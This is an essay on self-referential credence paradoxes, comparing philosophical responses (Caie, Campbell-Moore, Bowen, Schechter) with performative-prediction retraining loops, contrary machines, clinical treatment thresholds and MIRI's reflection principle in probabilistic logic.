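The diagonal lemma applies to any condition that the language can define. If C is such a condition on numbers from 0 to 1, there is a sentence that is true exactly when Annie's credence in it satisfies C. The response to this sentence is 1 where C holds and 0 everywhere else. Writing the condition down is enough to create a cutoff at exactly 0.5, while the same cutoff in an office requires a boss who can tell a confidence of 0.4999 from one of 0.5.

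Even a very erratic condition can leave Annie with a correct credence. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the third decimal digit of her credence in it is odd. Its response function switches between 0 and 1 a thousand times as her credence rises from 0 to 1. But if her credence is 0, the third digit is 0, so the sentence is false and her credence is right.

For these sentences, the response is always 0 or 1, so only 0 and 1 can be fixed points. A credence of 1 is a fixed point if C holds of 1, and a credence of 0 is a fixed point if C fails for 0. So there is no fixed point exactly when C holds of 0 and fails for 1, whatever C does in between. "Below 1/2", "less than 1" and "equal to 0" all meet this condition. "At least 1/2" does not, and Campbell-Moore calls the sentence built from it a probabilistic truthteller. Like the handstand, that sentence has fixed points at 0 and 1.

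Self-reference can also go with a continuous response. The sentence that is true exactly when Annie's credence in it lies between 0 and 1 has a constant response of 1, and she can safely be certain of it. For a continuous response that varies, we need a sentence that also depends on chance. Suppose that a machine will draw a number at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and consider

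(ρ) The number drawn is greater than Annie's credence in ρ.

If Annie's credence in ρ is p, the probability that ρ is true is 1 − p, as in Alice's original promotion case, so the fixed point is 1/2. If she has a credence of 1/2 in ρ and knows it, she should think ρ as likely as a draw above 1/2, which has probability 1/2. All three premises hold and no contradiction follows.

ρ refers to itself in the same way as π. If Annie learned that the machine had drawn exactly 1/2, ρ would become equivalent to π and she would be in trouble again. While she doesn't know the number, she averages over all the places where the cutoff might be, and the average is a straight line that crosses the diagonal.

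### Caie's case against the probability axioms

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie used the contradiction to attack the first premise. A rational person can surely know roughly how confident she is, and she can follow a proof in arithmetic. If she does both, her credences cannot obey the probability axioms. So it seems that rationality does not always require obeying them, and that probabilism, the thesis that it does, is false. Such a person might violate line 2 by having a credence of 1/2 in π while being certain that this credence is not below 1/2 and that π is true only if it is below 1/2.

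Caie contends that the positive arguments for probabilism, including one from accuracy and one from betting, also fail for sentences like π. The betting argument is that if someone's credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each look fair to her but together lose money whatever happens. Someone who obeys the axioms is normally safe from this. But suppose Annie's credence in π is 0.3. She considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if π is true, so she is willing to sell one, and she loses 70 cents because π is true. With a credence of 0.8, she would buy the ticket for 80 cents and get nothing back, because π would then be false. Campbell-Moore shows that any credences are open to such a loss, so avoiding it cannot be a reason for Annie to obey the axioms.

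The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument from calibration runs into a similar difficulty. As Mahtani explains it, van Fraassen's principle is that it is irrational to have credences that one can know in advance could never match the frequency of truths, however many similar claims one adds to the collection. Van Fraassen derived the probability axioms from this principle. But no credence in π can match the frequency, so by this principle Annie is irrational if she has any credence in π, even if she obeys the axioms.

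In a reply to Mahtani, Caie objects that a principle of rationality should not require the impossible. He suggests that the best substitute is to require a person's credences to come as close to the frequencies as they can. For π, the closest possible credence is 1/2. That credence makes π false and misses by 1/2, and every other credence misses by more. The negation of π is then true, so the closest credence in it is 1. The two credences add up to 1.5, but the axioms require a sum of 1.

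Mahtani prefers to save van Fraassen's argument by asking whether a set of credences could be calibrated if someone other than Annie held them. Caie replies that it is hard to see why this matters unless Annie herself should aim for calibration. His reply has some force, but his own view has surprising consequences. He proposes that, for both accuracy and betting, we judge credences only by how they would fare in the situation they bring about. Campbell-Moore finds that, by these standards, some sentences require an agent to have negative credences, to have different credences in logically equivalent claims, or to be wrong about her own credences. The last result is awkward for Caie because his first argument relied on the claim that a rational person can know her own credences. Campbell-Moore therefore rejects his standards. She suggests that Annie should keep her credences but not bet in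 accordance with them, so we can't always infer a rational person's credences from the odds she accepts.

### Keeping the axioms and losing introspection

The derivation from π needs only a rough kind of introspection, which is harder to reject than the exact kind. Introspection looks like the easiest premise to give up, since few people can say whether they are 60 or 65 percent sure that it will rain. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) report a related dispute over whether a coherent person's credences must match her estimates of her future ones. Critics there reject an argument because it assumes introspection, which they find implausible.

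In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) develop a theory that keeps the axioms. "Typefree" means that probability applies to all sentences, including those that mention probability. Their basic system, RKf, keeps classical logic and gives each sentence at most one number. Its Necessitation rule assigns probability 1 to anything the system proves.

RKf becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. To prove this, Cieśliński and colleagues use a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Suppose that λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The system proves that if λ has probability 1 then λ is false, and by Necessitation this conditional has probability 1 too. It follows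 that the negation of λ has probability 1, which is impossible if λ does. So λ does not have probability 1. But that is equivalent to λ, so the system has proved λ, and by Necessitation λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

This argument needs only the half of introspection that concerns claims the agent is certain of, but it needs the principle to be an axiom, so that the agent is certain of the principle itself. A particular agent may still happen to be certain of all her certainties, as long as the theory of rational credence does not prove that she is.

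RKf also cannot consistently include the principle that an agent who is less than certain of something is certain that she is less than certain, or its converse. Nor can it include the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true, which together with Necessitation leads to a relative of the liar paradox. So it must also exclude the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1. RKf has a rule that whatever it proves has probability 1, but it cannot prove this as a general statement. One introspective principle can be added consistently, namely that an agent who is certain that she is certain of something is certain of it.

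Schechter shows that giving up introspection is not enough. He considers a very weak principle about rational credence, that for any claim X, the rational credence in "X, and the rational credence in X is 0" is 0. Someone who gave any credence to that combination would be thinking that X might be true while it is irrational to think so. Now let L be a sentence provably equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". The principle implies that the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. The second half is equivalent to L, so the whole conjunction is too. The rational credence in L is therefore 0. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. But the rational credence in something we have proved is not 0, which is a contradiction.

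Unlike the derivation from π, the proof does not argue by cases. It also does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. RKf supplies all the other steps, so Schechter's principle cannot be added to RKf as an axiom either. Schechter thinks that rejecting the principle may be the best response, but that it comes close to giving up on any rule that ties a person's credences to her opinion about which credences are rational. He also considers a hierarchy of notions of credence, none of which applies to sentences about itself or about those above it, but this would bring back the restrictions that typefree theories were meant to avoid. Finally, he considers denying that L has a rational credence, but then some apparently meaningful sentences have none.

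### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore argues that the idea behind introspection is sound but badly formulated. In her version, if it is true that Annie's credence in X is at least 1/2, then Annie is certain that it is, and if it is true that her credence in X is not at least 1/2, then she is certain of that. The phrase "it is true that" usually adds nothing, but a language that can form π can also form the liar sentence, so a consistent theory of truth for that language cannot treat "X" and "it is true that X" as equivalent for every sentence X.

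Campbell-Moore shows where they differ by extending the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which gives sentences verdicts in stages. At first no sentence has a verdict. Sentences that do not mention truth, such as "0 = 0", then get their verdicts from the facts. At the next stage "it is true that 0 = 0" gets a verdict, and so on.

To include credences, Campbell-Moore adds possible situations and the weight an agent gives to each. Suppose an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent gives weight 1/2 to blue and 1/2 to red. First, "the ball is blue" becomes true or false in each situation. Then "the agent's credence that the ball is blue is 1/2" becomes true, and "the agent is certain that her credence is 1/2" becomes true one stage later.

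A sentence about an agent's credence is assigned a truth value only when no later stage can change it. Suppose three situations have equal weight, and X is true in one, false in another and still undecided in the third. At this stage, the agent's credence in X is only a range, from 1/3 to 2/3. It is therefore true that her credence is at least 0.3 and false that it is at least 0.7, but whether it is at least 0.5 is still undecided.

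Later stages add verdicts but never withdraw them, so the process must reach a fixed point of the whole procedure, where another round would leave the verdicts unchanged. This fixed point exists despite π, because it depends on the growth of the verdicts and not on the continuity that Brouwer's theorem requires. π can be judged true only after it has been judged false in situations that together have more than half the weight, and false only after it has been judged true in situations with at least half. Any verdict on π therefore requires an earlier one, so π never gets a verdict and its credence is the whole range from 0 to 1.

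Campbell-Moore then counts open claims about credence as false, which turns the result into an ordinary model, where every sentence is either true or false. "Annie's credence in π is 1/2 or more" is open, so it counts as false, and its negation, π, holds in the model. But the model's truth predicate still does not apply to π. The new introspection principle therefore does not require Annie to be certain that her credence is not 1/2 or more, and the derivation stops at line 3.

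Consistency requires concessions about both truth and probability. π holds in the model, but Annie cannot say in the model that π is true. The credences also violate the usual probability axioms, because "the liar is true or it is not" is a logical truth but the lower end of its probability range is 0. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore accepts that this means rejecting probabilism, as Caie does, though she does so more cautiously. Sentences whose truth values can be traced back to ordinary facts still get ordinary probabilities, and "0 = 0, or the liar is true" still gets probability 1.

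Another theory in her thesis keeps classical logic and the probability axioms, and revises credences repeatedly, much like a forecaster who keeps publishing the last outcome. If Annie's next credence were always the latest truth value of π, she would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. In one version, her credence is instead the fraction of earlier stages at which π was true. Starting from 0, her credence becomes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The full theory continues the sequence beyond all the finite stages. Its drawback is that it is hard to identify any one stage as correct.

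### Suspending judgment

Bowen concludes that Annie should suspend judgment about π. Bowen represents suspended judgment by imprecise credences, which are sets of credence functions instead of single ones. This differs from a credence of 1/2, which is the attitude most people have to a fair coin, and which makes π false. On her reading, the set shows that the agent lacks certain comparisons. Annie need not consider π more likely than heads on a coin toss, or less likely, or equally likely. Bowen treats this as a definite attitude in its own right, not a precise credence that Annie has failed to notice. This again weakens probabilism, because a rational person no longer needs a single number for every claim she considers.

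This proposal faces a revenge problem, a new sentence that recreates the paradox by referring to the proposed solution. One such sentence is true exactly when Annie either suspends judgment about it or has a credence below 1/2 in it. If she suspends judgment, the sentence is true, and she can work that out, so she should be certain of it. But if she becomes certain, the sentence is false.

Bowen responds to revenge by saying that Annie's attitude should be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which set of credences she has. A further sentence can mention indeterminate attitudes, to which Bowen replies with indeterminacy at the next level, and so on without end. The diagonal lemma makes this series hard to stop, because if the language can describe the recommended attitude, it also contains a sentence that is true exactly when Annie takes that attitude to it or has a low credence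 in it.

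## Jumps in causal loops: thresholds and contrary machines

A response function like π's can arise without a self-referential sentence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors gave an example in 2020 to show why retraining needs some limit on how abruptly the data can change. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 if θ is 1/2 or more. This is the same response function as π's, with a deployed model in place of Annie's credence. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the example but make the outcome 1 instead of 0 at θ = 1/2.

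Neither version has a stable model. When θ is low, the data are all ones, so the best-fitting model is 1. When θ is high, the data are all zeros, so the best-fitting model is 0. A developer who deploys 0 and keeps retraining therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

### Retraining and the revision theory of truth

The liar alternates in the same way in the revision theory of truth, which the philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a 1993 book. They define a sentence as true exactly when things are as it states, and they accept that this definition is circular. We can't use a circular definition to determine outright which sentences are true, but we can use it to improve a guess. We guess which sentences are true, work out whether things are as each sentence states under that guess, and use the results as the next guess. Ordinary sentences soon settle on one value, whatever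 the first guess was. If we guess that the liar is not true, then things are as it states, so we count it as true in the next guess and as not true in the one after that.

On the values 0 and 1, the rules for the liar and for retraining are the same function, which takes t to 1 − t. Both rules also stay fixed. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, and the revision rule for the liar is the same at every stage.

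However, each stage of revision is only a hypothesis about the liar's truth value, not a moment in time, and we have no more reason to accept one stage than its neighbours as a description of how things are. Each round of retraining, by contrast, actually happens. When the developer deploys 0, the outcomes really are 1, and she can stop there, wait, or switch to another method.

Annie could turn the revision of π into a process in time, which nobody can do for the liar sentence. She would set her credence each evening to π's current truth value. This works because π's truth value depends on her credence, which really changes.

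Retraining still resembles revision if the developer fits each new model to all the data so far, giving every round equal weight. With squared error, the best model is the average of the past outcomes. Starting from 0, the 2020 version of the example gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and so on, the same sequence that Campbell-Moore's revision theory gives for π. Farina and Perdomo's version gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2 from above. (The formula they print gives averages at or below 1/2, which fits the 2020 rule better than their own.) In both versions the models settle near 1/2 while the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, and 1/2 is not a fixed point.

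The two sequences differ only after infinitely many steps, which a developer never completes. Revision theorists continue past every finite stage to see which sentences have settled. Hannes Leitgeb's 2012 revision account of probability went as far as the first infinite stage, and Campbell-Moore's goes beyond it.

### A lamp that lights when Annie doubts it

The iteration is therefore the same, but the contradiction in π came from what Annie knows about herself rather than from iteration. To see whether that reasoning also applies to a causal loop, we can replace π with a machine. A headset measures Annie's credence that a lamp will light, and a moment later it switches the lamp on if and only if that credence is below 1/2.

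The derivation of the contradiction from π used the equivalence only once, to show that Annie's credences in its two sides must be equal. That step requires her to be certain of the equivalence, but it doesn't matter whether her certainty comes from arithmetic or from an engineer. So if she obeys the probability axioms, knows on which side of 1/2 her credence lies, and is certain that the machine works, she faces the same contradiction.

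But she need not be certain that the machine works, and we can calculate how much she may trust it. Let L be the claim that the lamp will light, B the claim that her credence in L is below 1/2, and W the claim that the machine works this time, meaning that L is true exactly when B is. Let c(L) be her credence in L, and likewise for other claims, and suppose that c(L) = x.

If x is below 1/2, she is certain of B by introspection. Given B, the machine works just in case the lamp lights, so c(W) = x. If x is 1/2 or more, she is certain that B is false. The machine then works just in case the lamp stays dark, so c(W) = 1 − x. Either way,

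c(W) = the smaller of x and 1 − x,

which is never more than 1/2. A coherent, introspective person can be at most 50 percent confident that the machine works, and she reaches 50 percent only if she thinks the lamp as likely to light as not. If she is 90 percent sure that it will light, she can give the machine only 10 percent.

This bound is the real difference between the lamp and π. Annie can assign coherent credences in many ways for the lamp but in none for π, because the equivalence for π is a theorem. Each coherent assignment for the lamp includes serious doubt about a piece of engineering.

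Being a little unsure of her own credence would let her trust the machine only a little more, just as a small doubt helped little with π. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) argues that such doubt is perfectly rational. People make mistakes about how confident they are, so even someone with flawless access to her own credences could not reasonably be certain that it is flawless. But a doubt of δ about which side of 1/2 her credence is on raises the bound on c(W) only to 1/2 + δ. To be 95 percent confident in the machine, she would have to be at least 45 percent unsure whether she thinks the lamp more likely to light than not.

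Christensen's main target is a principle he calls SR, for self-respect, which requires my credence in a claim to be n on the supposition that my credence in it is n. In terms of response functions, SR treats every n as a fixed point, and anyone who trusts the lamp violates it for every n. Christensen rejects SR for reasons that don't involve feedback. Suppose psychologists tell him that he probably has a credence of about one in ten thousand that he is the Messiah, as most people brought up in his culture do. Millions of people with that credence are not the Messiah, so on the supposition that he shares it, he should put the chance below one in a million. So a person can reasonably think their own credence is badly out of line with the facts, as long as they aren't sure what that credence is. Annie's problem arises when she knows her credence well enough to correct it and finds that the correction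 makes it wrong again.

### Can evidence make someone believe in the machine?

Suppose Annie has watched the headset work on ten thousand other people. She is almost certain it will work on the next person, until she learns that she is the next person. The bound now requires her to lower her probability to 1/2 or less, although the machine hasn't changed.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, accept this kind of result. They distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable (it tracks the truth poorly) from learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong), and hold that the two call for very different responses. They also prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject. The bound of 1/2 on Annie's trust in the headset is such a limit for a single claim.

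Christensen recounts one of Egan and Elga's examples. A geologist, Professor X, studies the record of a Professor Z and reasonably concludes that most of Z's opinions about geology are false. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. They think she should change her geological opinions until she no longer has reason to expect them to be wrong. This is good advice about geology, because her opinions don't affect the rocks. It doesn't help Annie, because the headset will measure whatever credence she changes to. Of her two conflicting beliefs, she can revise only the one about the headset.

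An older version of the case concerns belief rather than credence. According to Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Earl Conee imagined in 1982 a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. Conee thought that someone wearing it should suspend judgment about whether her brain is in the state. She would then know that she doesn't believe it is, and that if she doesn't believe it is, it is, but Conee allowed her not to draw the conclusion. Roy Sorensen objected in 1987 that a rational person cannot ignore a one-step inference from premises she accepts. He thought she should refuse to accept that the device works on her, whatever the evidence, because it is reasonable to accept serious drawbacks to avoid a position that one cannot hold consistently.

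Annie could safely suspend judgment if the machine were contrary only when she was nearly sure. Suppose the lamp always lights when her credence is below 0.1, never lights when it is above 0.9, and otherwise depends on a coin toss. She is bound to be wrong if she is nearly sure either way, but between those thresholds the chance of lighting is 1/2, so a credence of 1/2 is a fixed point. Raleigh makes the corresponding point about belief. If a claim is false when someone believes it and true when she disbelieves it, but the condition doesn't cover people who do neither, there is much less of a dilemma.

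How reasonable Sorensen's refusal is depends on the evidence. If the ten thousand people did not know what the headset does, their credences stayed still while it read them. Annie's may be swinging back and forth, so she has some grounds to suspect that it will fail on her. But researchers could repeat the trials on people who know exactly what the headset does. If it worked on them too, Annie's only basis for doubt would be her inability to believe otherwise, while a bystander with the same evidence could be certain that it works. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) argues on different grounds that believing oneself an anti-expert is not always irrational, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by doing so.

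Refusal is also unavailable when the equivalence does not rest on evidence. Campbell-Moore makes this objection for π, and Raleigh offers an example that needs no arithmetic. Suppose Selma considers the judgment "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in her mind at the time. If she makes the judgment, it is part of the state she is thinking about, and she is wrong. The example involves no device that she could distrust, and Raleigh argues that she can work out by reflection alone that she has no stable position on such a judgment.

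### Paradoxes of belief without self-reference

In the lamp example, L is an ordinary claim about a bulb. It doesn't refer to itself or to anyone's beliefs, and we can describe the case without a language that has a diagonal lemma. This matters for a proposal by the logicians Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason, who responded to liar-like paradoxes about knowledge and belief by treating these notions as operators, so that no sentence can refer to itself.

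Robert Koons's *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010) reports that Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp, and separately Donald Perlis, had shown that banning self-reference is not enough by itself. Koons has also constructed paradoxes that have no self-reference. Raleigh points out that in these paradoxes a person instead has extremely strong evidence that some claim holds exactly when she cannot justifiably believe it. The facts then supply the equivalence, as the diagonal lemma does for π, so banning certain sentences removes only one source of the problem, and a theory of rational belief must still cover the lamp.

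### Predictor and Avoider

In 1964 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a contrary agent to attack the thesis that every event is foreseeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic paradoxes summarizes his argument. Predictor has all the data, laws and calculating power needed to predict other people's choices. Avoider wants above all to do something other than what Predictor predicts. If Predictor announces a prediction, Avoider does the opposite, so Predictor keeps it secret. But Avoider has the same information and calculating power, so he can work out the prediction and still defeat it. Scriven concluded that even the best possible predictor cannot predict Avoider.

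If Scriven were right, secrecy would not protect a forecaster from causal feedback. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that he had assumed without argument that both agents can finish their calculations. To predict Avoider, Predictor has to work through Avoider's reasoning, which includes Avoider's reconstruction of Predictor's reasoning. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other takes. If Avoider takes a thousand steps, Predictor needs 1,001, but then Avoider needs 1,002. Either could do enough calculation to beat any given amount by the other, but no pair of amounts is enough for both. Scriven's story requires both to do enough, so the pair it describes is impossible.

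The lamp avoids this objection because the headset measures Annie's credence after she has formed it instead of calculating it, and the measurement takes the same time however long she thought. But the lamp gives much less support to Scriven's conclusion, since anyone else who can see the reading can easily predict what the lamp will do. The example shows only that a particular person may be unable to predict a particular event correctly, even when the event is fully determined.

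The encyclopedia also describes a contrary machine for choices, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A psychologist who is right 90 percent of the time predicts whether someone will take a red box or a blue one, then puts one dollar in the box he expects her to take and ten in the other. If she is about to take the red box, she should expect it to hold 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.90 dollars and the blue one to hold 9.10, so she has reason to switch. Once she is about to take the blue box, she should expect the red one to hold more, so she has reason to switch back.

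Let p be her credence that she will take the red box. Red is the better choice when p is below 1/2, and blue is better when p is above 1/2, so the change is as abrupt as the lamp's. But at exactly 1/2 the boxes are equally good, and she has no reason to switch. If she may break a tie by taking red with probability 1/2, then p = 1/2 is self-consistent. There is no such tie in the lamp case, because the headset switches the lamp off at 1/2 just as it does at 0.9.

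### A treatment threshold

Nobody sells a lamp like Annie's, but any institution that acts on a prediction above a cutoff can create the same kind of jump. Suppose every patient at a clinic has a 0.4 risk of relapse without treatment and a 0.2 risk with it. A model gives each patient a score, which is meant to be the probability of relapse, and the doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 0.3. The response function is

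r(p) = 0.4 if p < 0.3, and 0.2 if p ≥ 0.3.

No score is self-consistent. The only candidates are 0.4 and 0.2, since these are the only relapse risks that occur. Patients who score 0.4 get treatment and relapse at a rate of 0.2, while those who score 0.2 go untreated and relapse at a rate of 0.4. If the clinic retrains the model each year on the previous year's records, the scores alternate between 0.4 and 0.2, and nobody gets treatment every second year.

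The jump here is from 0.4 to 0.2 instead of from 1 to 0, so a score can be closer to correct than Annie's credence in π can be. A score of 0.3 is wrong by 0.1, and no score does better, whereas every credence in π is wrong by at least 1/2.

The clinic has no consistent score only when the cutoff is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.15, for example, a score of 0.2 leads to treatment and is correct, and with a cutoff of 0.45, a score of 0.4 leads to no treatment and is correct. The inconsistency also depends on the treatment lowering risk. Suppose instead that a bank charges higher interest to customers whose predicted risk of default is 0.3 or more, and the higher payments raise their actual risk from 0.2 to 0.4. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 are then both self-consistent, so the bank could charge the same customers a low rate or a high one and its predictions would be confirmed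 either way.

Patients differ in risk, so a cutoff usually leaves only some of them without a consistent score. Suppose that patients who score 0.3 or more are treated, and that treatment halves a patient's untreated risk, u. A patient with u below 0.3 has the consistent score u and gets no treatment. A patient with u of 0.6 or more has the consistent score u/2, which is still high enough to bring treatment. Only patients with u between 0.3 and 0.6 have no consistent score, because treatment would lower their risk from above the cutoff to below it.

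The clinic could also redefine the score as the patient's risk without treatment. Every patient in the original example would then score 0.4 and get treatment, and the score would not have to change. But the score would no longer be a forecast of what will happen to the patient, and the clinic could not check it directly against the records of treated patients.

Farina and Perdomo note that jumps commonly arise when people choose actions by comparing a prediction with a cutoff, as schools do when they offer help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating. Earlier guarantees for retraining did not cover such cases because they required the sensitivity to be bounded. At the clinic, moving every score from 0.299 to 0.301 changes the relapse rate by 0.2, a hundred times the change in the scores. That ratio grows without limit as the two scores approach the cutoff from opposite sides,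 so the sensitivity has no finite bound.

### Noise in the reading of the score

Now suppose the doctors don't read the score exactly. They see the score p plus a random error, drawn separately for each patient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and they treat the patient if what they see is at least 0.3. The probability of treatment is then Φ((p − 0.3)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. So

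r(p) = 0.4 − 0.2 × Φ((p − 0.3)/σ).

This function is continuous for every σ above 0, and 0.3 is a fixed point because the doctors treat half the patients at that score and the average of 0.4 and 0.2 is 0.3. The same formula applies if the doctors read scores perfectly but their personal cutoffs vary around 0.3 with standard deviation σ.

Retraining converges to the fixed point only if the slope of r there is between −1 and 1. The slope of Φ at 0 is about 0.4, so the slope of r at 0.3 is about −0.08/σ.

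| σ | Slope at 0.3 | Start | Next scores under retraining | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.6 | 0.31 | 0.284, 0.325, 0.262, 0.355, 0.227 | alternates between about 0.21 and 0.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.232, 0.351, 0.261, 0.330, 0.276 | converges to 0.3 |

If the noise is below the borderline of σ ≈ 0.08, the clinic goes through nearly the same swings as it did with a sharp cutoff, even though a consistent score exists. The clinic could still reach 0.3 by correcting only part of the way each time.

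Noise makes the score right on average by making treatment partly arbitrary. The doctors treat some patients with a score of 0.3 and not others, for no medical reason, and once the decision is known, neither group's risk is 0.3. If some patients score 0.2 or 0.4 for other reasons, noise with σ = 0.1 also leads the doctors to treat 16 percent of those at 0.2 and leave 16 percent of those at 0.4 untreated.

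A larger jump needs more noise. For a drop of size J at a cutoff, with equal noise in both directions, the slope at the cutoff is about −0.4J/σ, so σ has to exceed 0.4J to keep the slope above −1. For Annie's lamp, J is 1, so σ would have to exceed 0.4 on a scale of length 1. With that much noise, the lamp would stay dark about one time in ten even if she were certain it would stay dark.

But Annie can adopt a credence of 1/2 without retraining if she works out that any amount of noise makes it self-consistent for her. Her situation is then the same as with the sentence ρ, where a random draw decides the cutoff.

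### Are there jumps in nature?

All physical instruments have some noise, and many respond continuously to what they measure, so perhaps a true jump never occurs outside logic and mathematics. A general argument by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport supports this idea. In "Buridan's Principle", written in the 1980s and published in 2012, he argues that no device can be guaranteed to make a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two equal bales of hay.

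The argument uses the intermediate value theorem. Suppose that the device's state after one second depends continuously on its input, as it does under the usual laws of classical physics. If some inputs lead to "yes" and others to "no", then as the input moves gradually from one group to the other, the state must pass through the states in between. Some input therefore leaves the device undecided after one second. Some input would still leave it undecided after an hour, though a different one. Engineers know this problem from circuits that determine which of two electrical signals arrived first, and that occasionally hover between the two answers.

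If Annie's headset responds continuously to the state of her brain, its response doesn't quite jump as her credence changes. For some credences extremely close to 1/2, the lamp is neither properly on nor properly off at the deadline. With a little noise, the probability that the lamp is on varies smoothly across this range of credences, and the range contains a fixed point.

In practice this fixed point is nearly useless. A typical switching circuit amplifies small differences exponentially, so the range of inputs that leave it undecided shrinks exponentially with the time allowed. After fifty time constants, the range is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Annie cannot hold her credence steady to that precision, and the slope there is so steep that she could never reach it by correcting herself. Lamport's principle doesn't apply to π, because π's truth condition sets a perfectly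 sharp cutoff without any device that takes time to compare Annie's credence with 1/2.

The clinic's cutoff can be perfectly sharp too. A computer stores a score as one of finitely many numbers. If it records scores in hundredths, no score falls between 0.29 and 0.30, and an automatic rule can send every patient with 0.30 to treatment and none with 0.29. Lamport's argument may apply to the instruments that measured the patient's blood pressure, but the computer compares the score with the cutoff after those measurements have become digits, so the input to the comparison does not vary continuously.

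Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to this set of scores because a finite grid with gaps is not convex. Continuity doesn't help either, since every function on a finite grid is technically continuous. The smallest possible error depends instead on how much the response changes from one grid point to the next. With noise of σ = 0.05 in the reading, the slope is never steeper than −1.6. Even if the fixed point fell between two scores in hundredths, the nearer one would be within 0.005 of it, with an error of at most 0.005 × 2.6, or 0.013. Without noise, the best score is wrong by 0.1, and a finer grid does not reduce the error.

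## How probabilistic logics and logical inductors handle the sentence

Annie's trouble with π comes from the gap in its response graph at 1/2. Suppose we fill the gap with a vertical line, so that every value from 0 to 1 counts as an acceptable response to a credence of exactly 1/2:

R(p) = {1} if p < 1/2, [0, 1] if p = 1/2, and {0} if p > 1/2.

Each credence now has a closed, convex set of responses, and these sets change without sudden gaps as the credence changes. Kakutani's theorem therefore guarantees that some credence belongs to its own set, and here that credence is 1/2. Ties between models filled the same kind of gap in the retraining example where 0 was stable.

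In that example the models tied, whereas π is false if Annie's credence is exactly 1/2. A theory that fills the gap must therefore explain what the extra responses are. Logicians and computer scientists have done this in different ways, and each explanation works only if nothing in the theory can test exactly for the threshold.

### Introspection up to any margin of error

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, released a draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász about a language that contains its own probability function. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects to theories that leave some sentences neither true nor false, because these theories don't limit how many sentences stay undefined and have no predicate that picks out the undefined ones. Campbell-Moore's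 Kripke-style theory, for instance, gives Annie only a range for her credence in π. The four authors wanted to give every sentence a single probability.

They require Annie's credences to be coherent, which means that her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Coherent credences obey the probability axioms. The authors would also have liked her to know her own credences exactly, so that for all rational numbers a and b

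a < c(φ) < b if and only if c("a < c(φ) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent credences satisfy this condition. Cieśliński and colleagues' sentence λ is equivalent to "Annie's credence in λ is below 1". If Annie's credences satisfied the condition, her credence in λ would be below 1 exactly when it was 1.

The authors therefore kept only the other half, which they call the reflection principle:

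if a < c(φ) < b, then c("a < c(φ) < b") = 1.

If Annie's credence in φ is 0.3, she is certain that it lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. But every open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers slightly below it, so she need not be certain that her credence is at least 0.3.

The principle fixes her credence in π at 1/2. If c(π) were below or above 1/2, she would be certain which, and the earlier contradiction would follow. If c(π) is exactly 1/2, no open interval ending at 1/2 contains it, so the principle does not make her certain of either side and the contradiction does not follow.

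If the sentence uses another threshold p instead of 1/2, its credence is p. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the case of p = 0.3, where the agent thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that its credence is slightly under 0.3 and a 70 percent chance that it is slightly over.

So Annie can know her credence in π to a billion decimal places and still have no better than even confidence about which side of the cutoff it is on. Even confidence is also the most that the original contradiction allowed her. Caie's argument assumed that a rational person could be more confident than that, and this Annie is at credences like 0.3 or 0.8, failing only at the threshold. She also cannot know that her credence is exactly 1/2. A credence of exactly 1/2 would make π false, so her credence in "it is exactly 1/2" is at most 1/2.

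The vertical line represents Annie's opinion about her own credence and does not change π's truth condition, so her credence is coherent but still differs from π's truth value by 1/2.

### Why the proof needs open intervals

The argument about π shows what Annie's credence must be if she satisfies the reflection principle. It does not show that anyone can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, including long chains of sentences about the credences assigned to one another. The proof that this is possible uses Kakutani's theorem.

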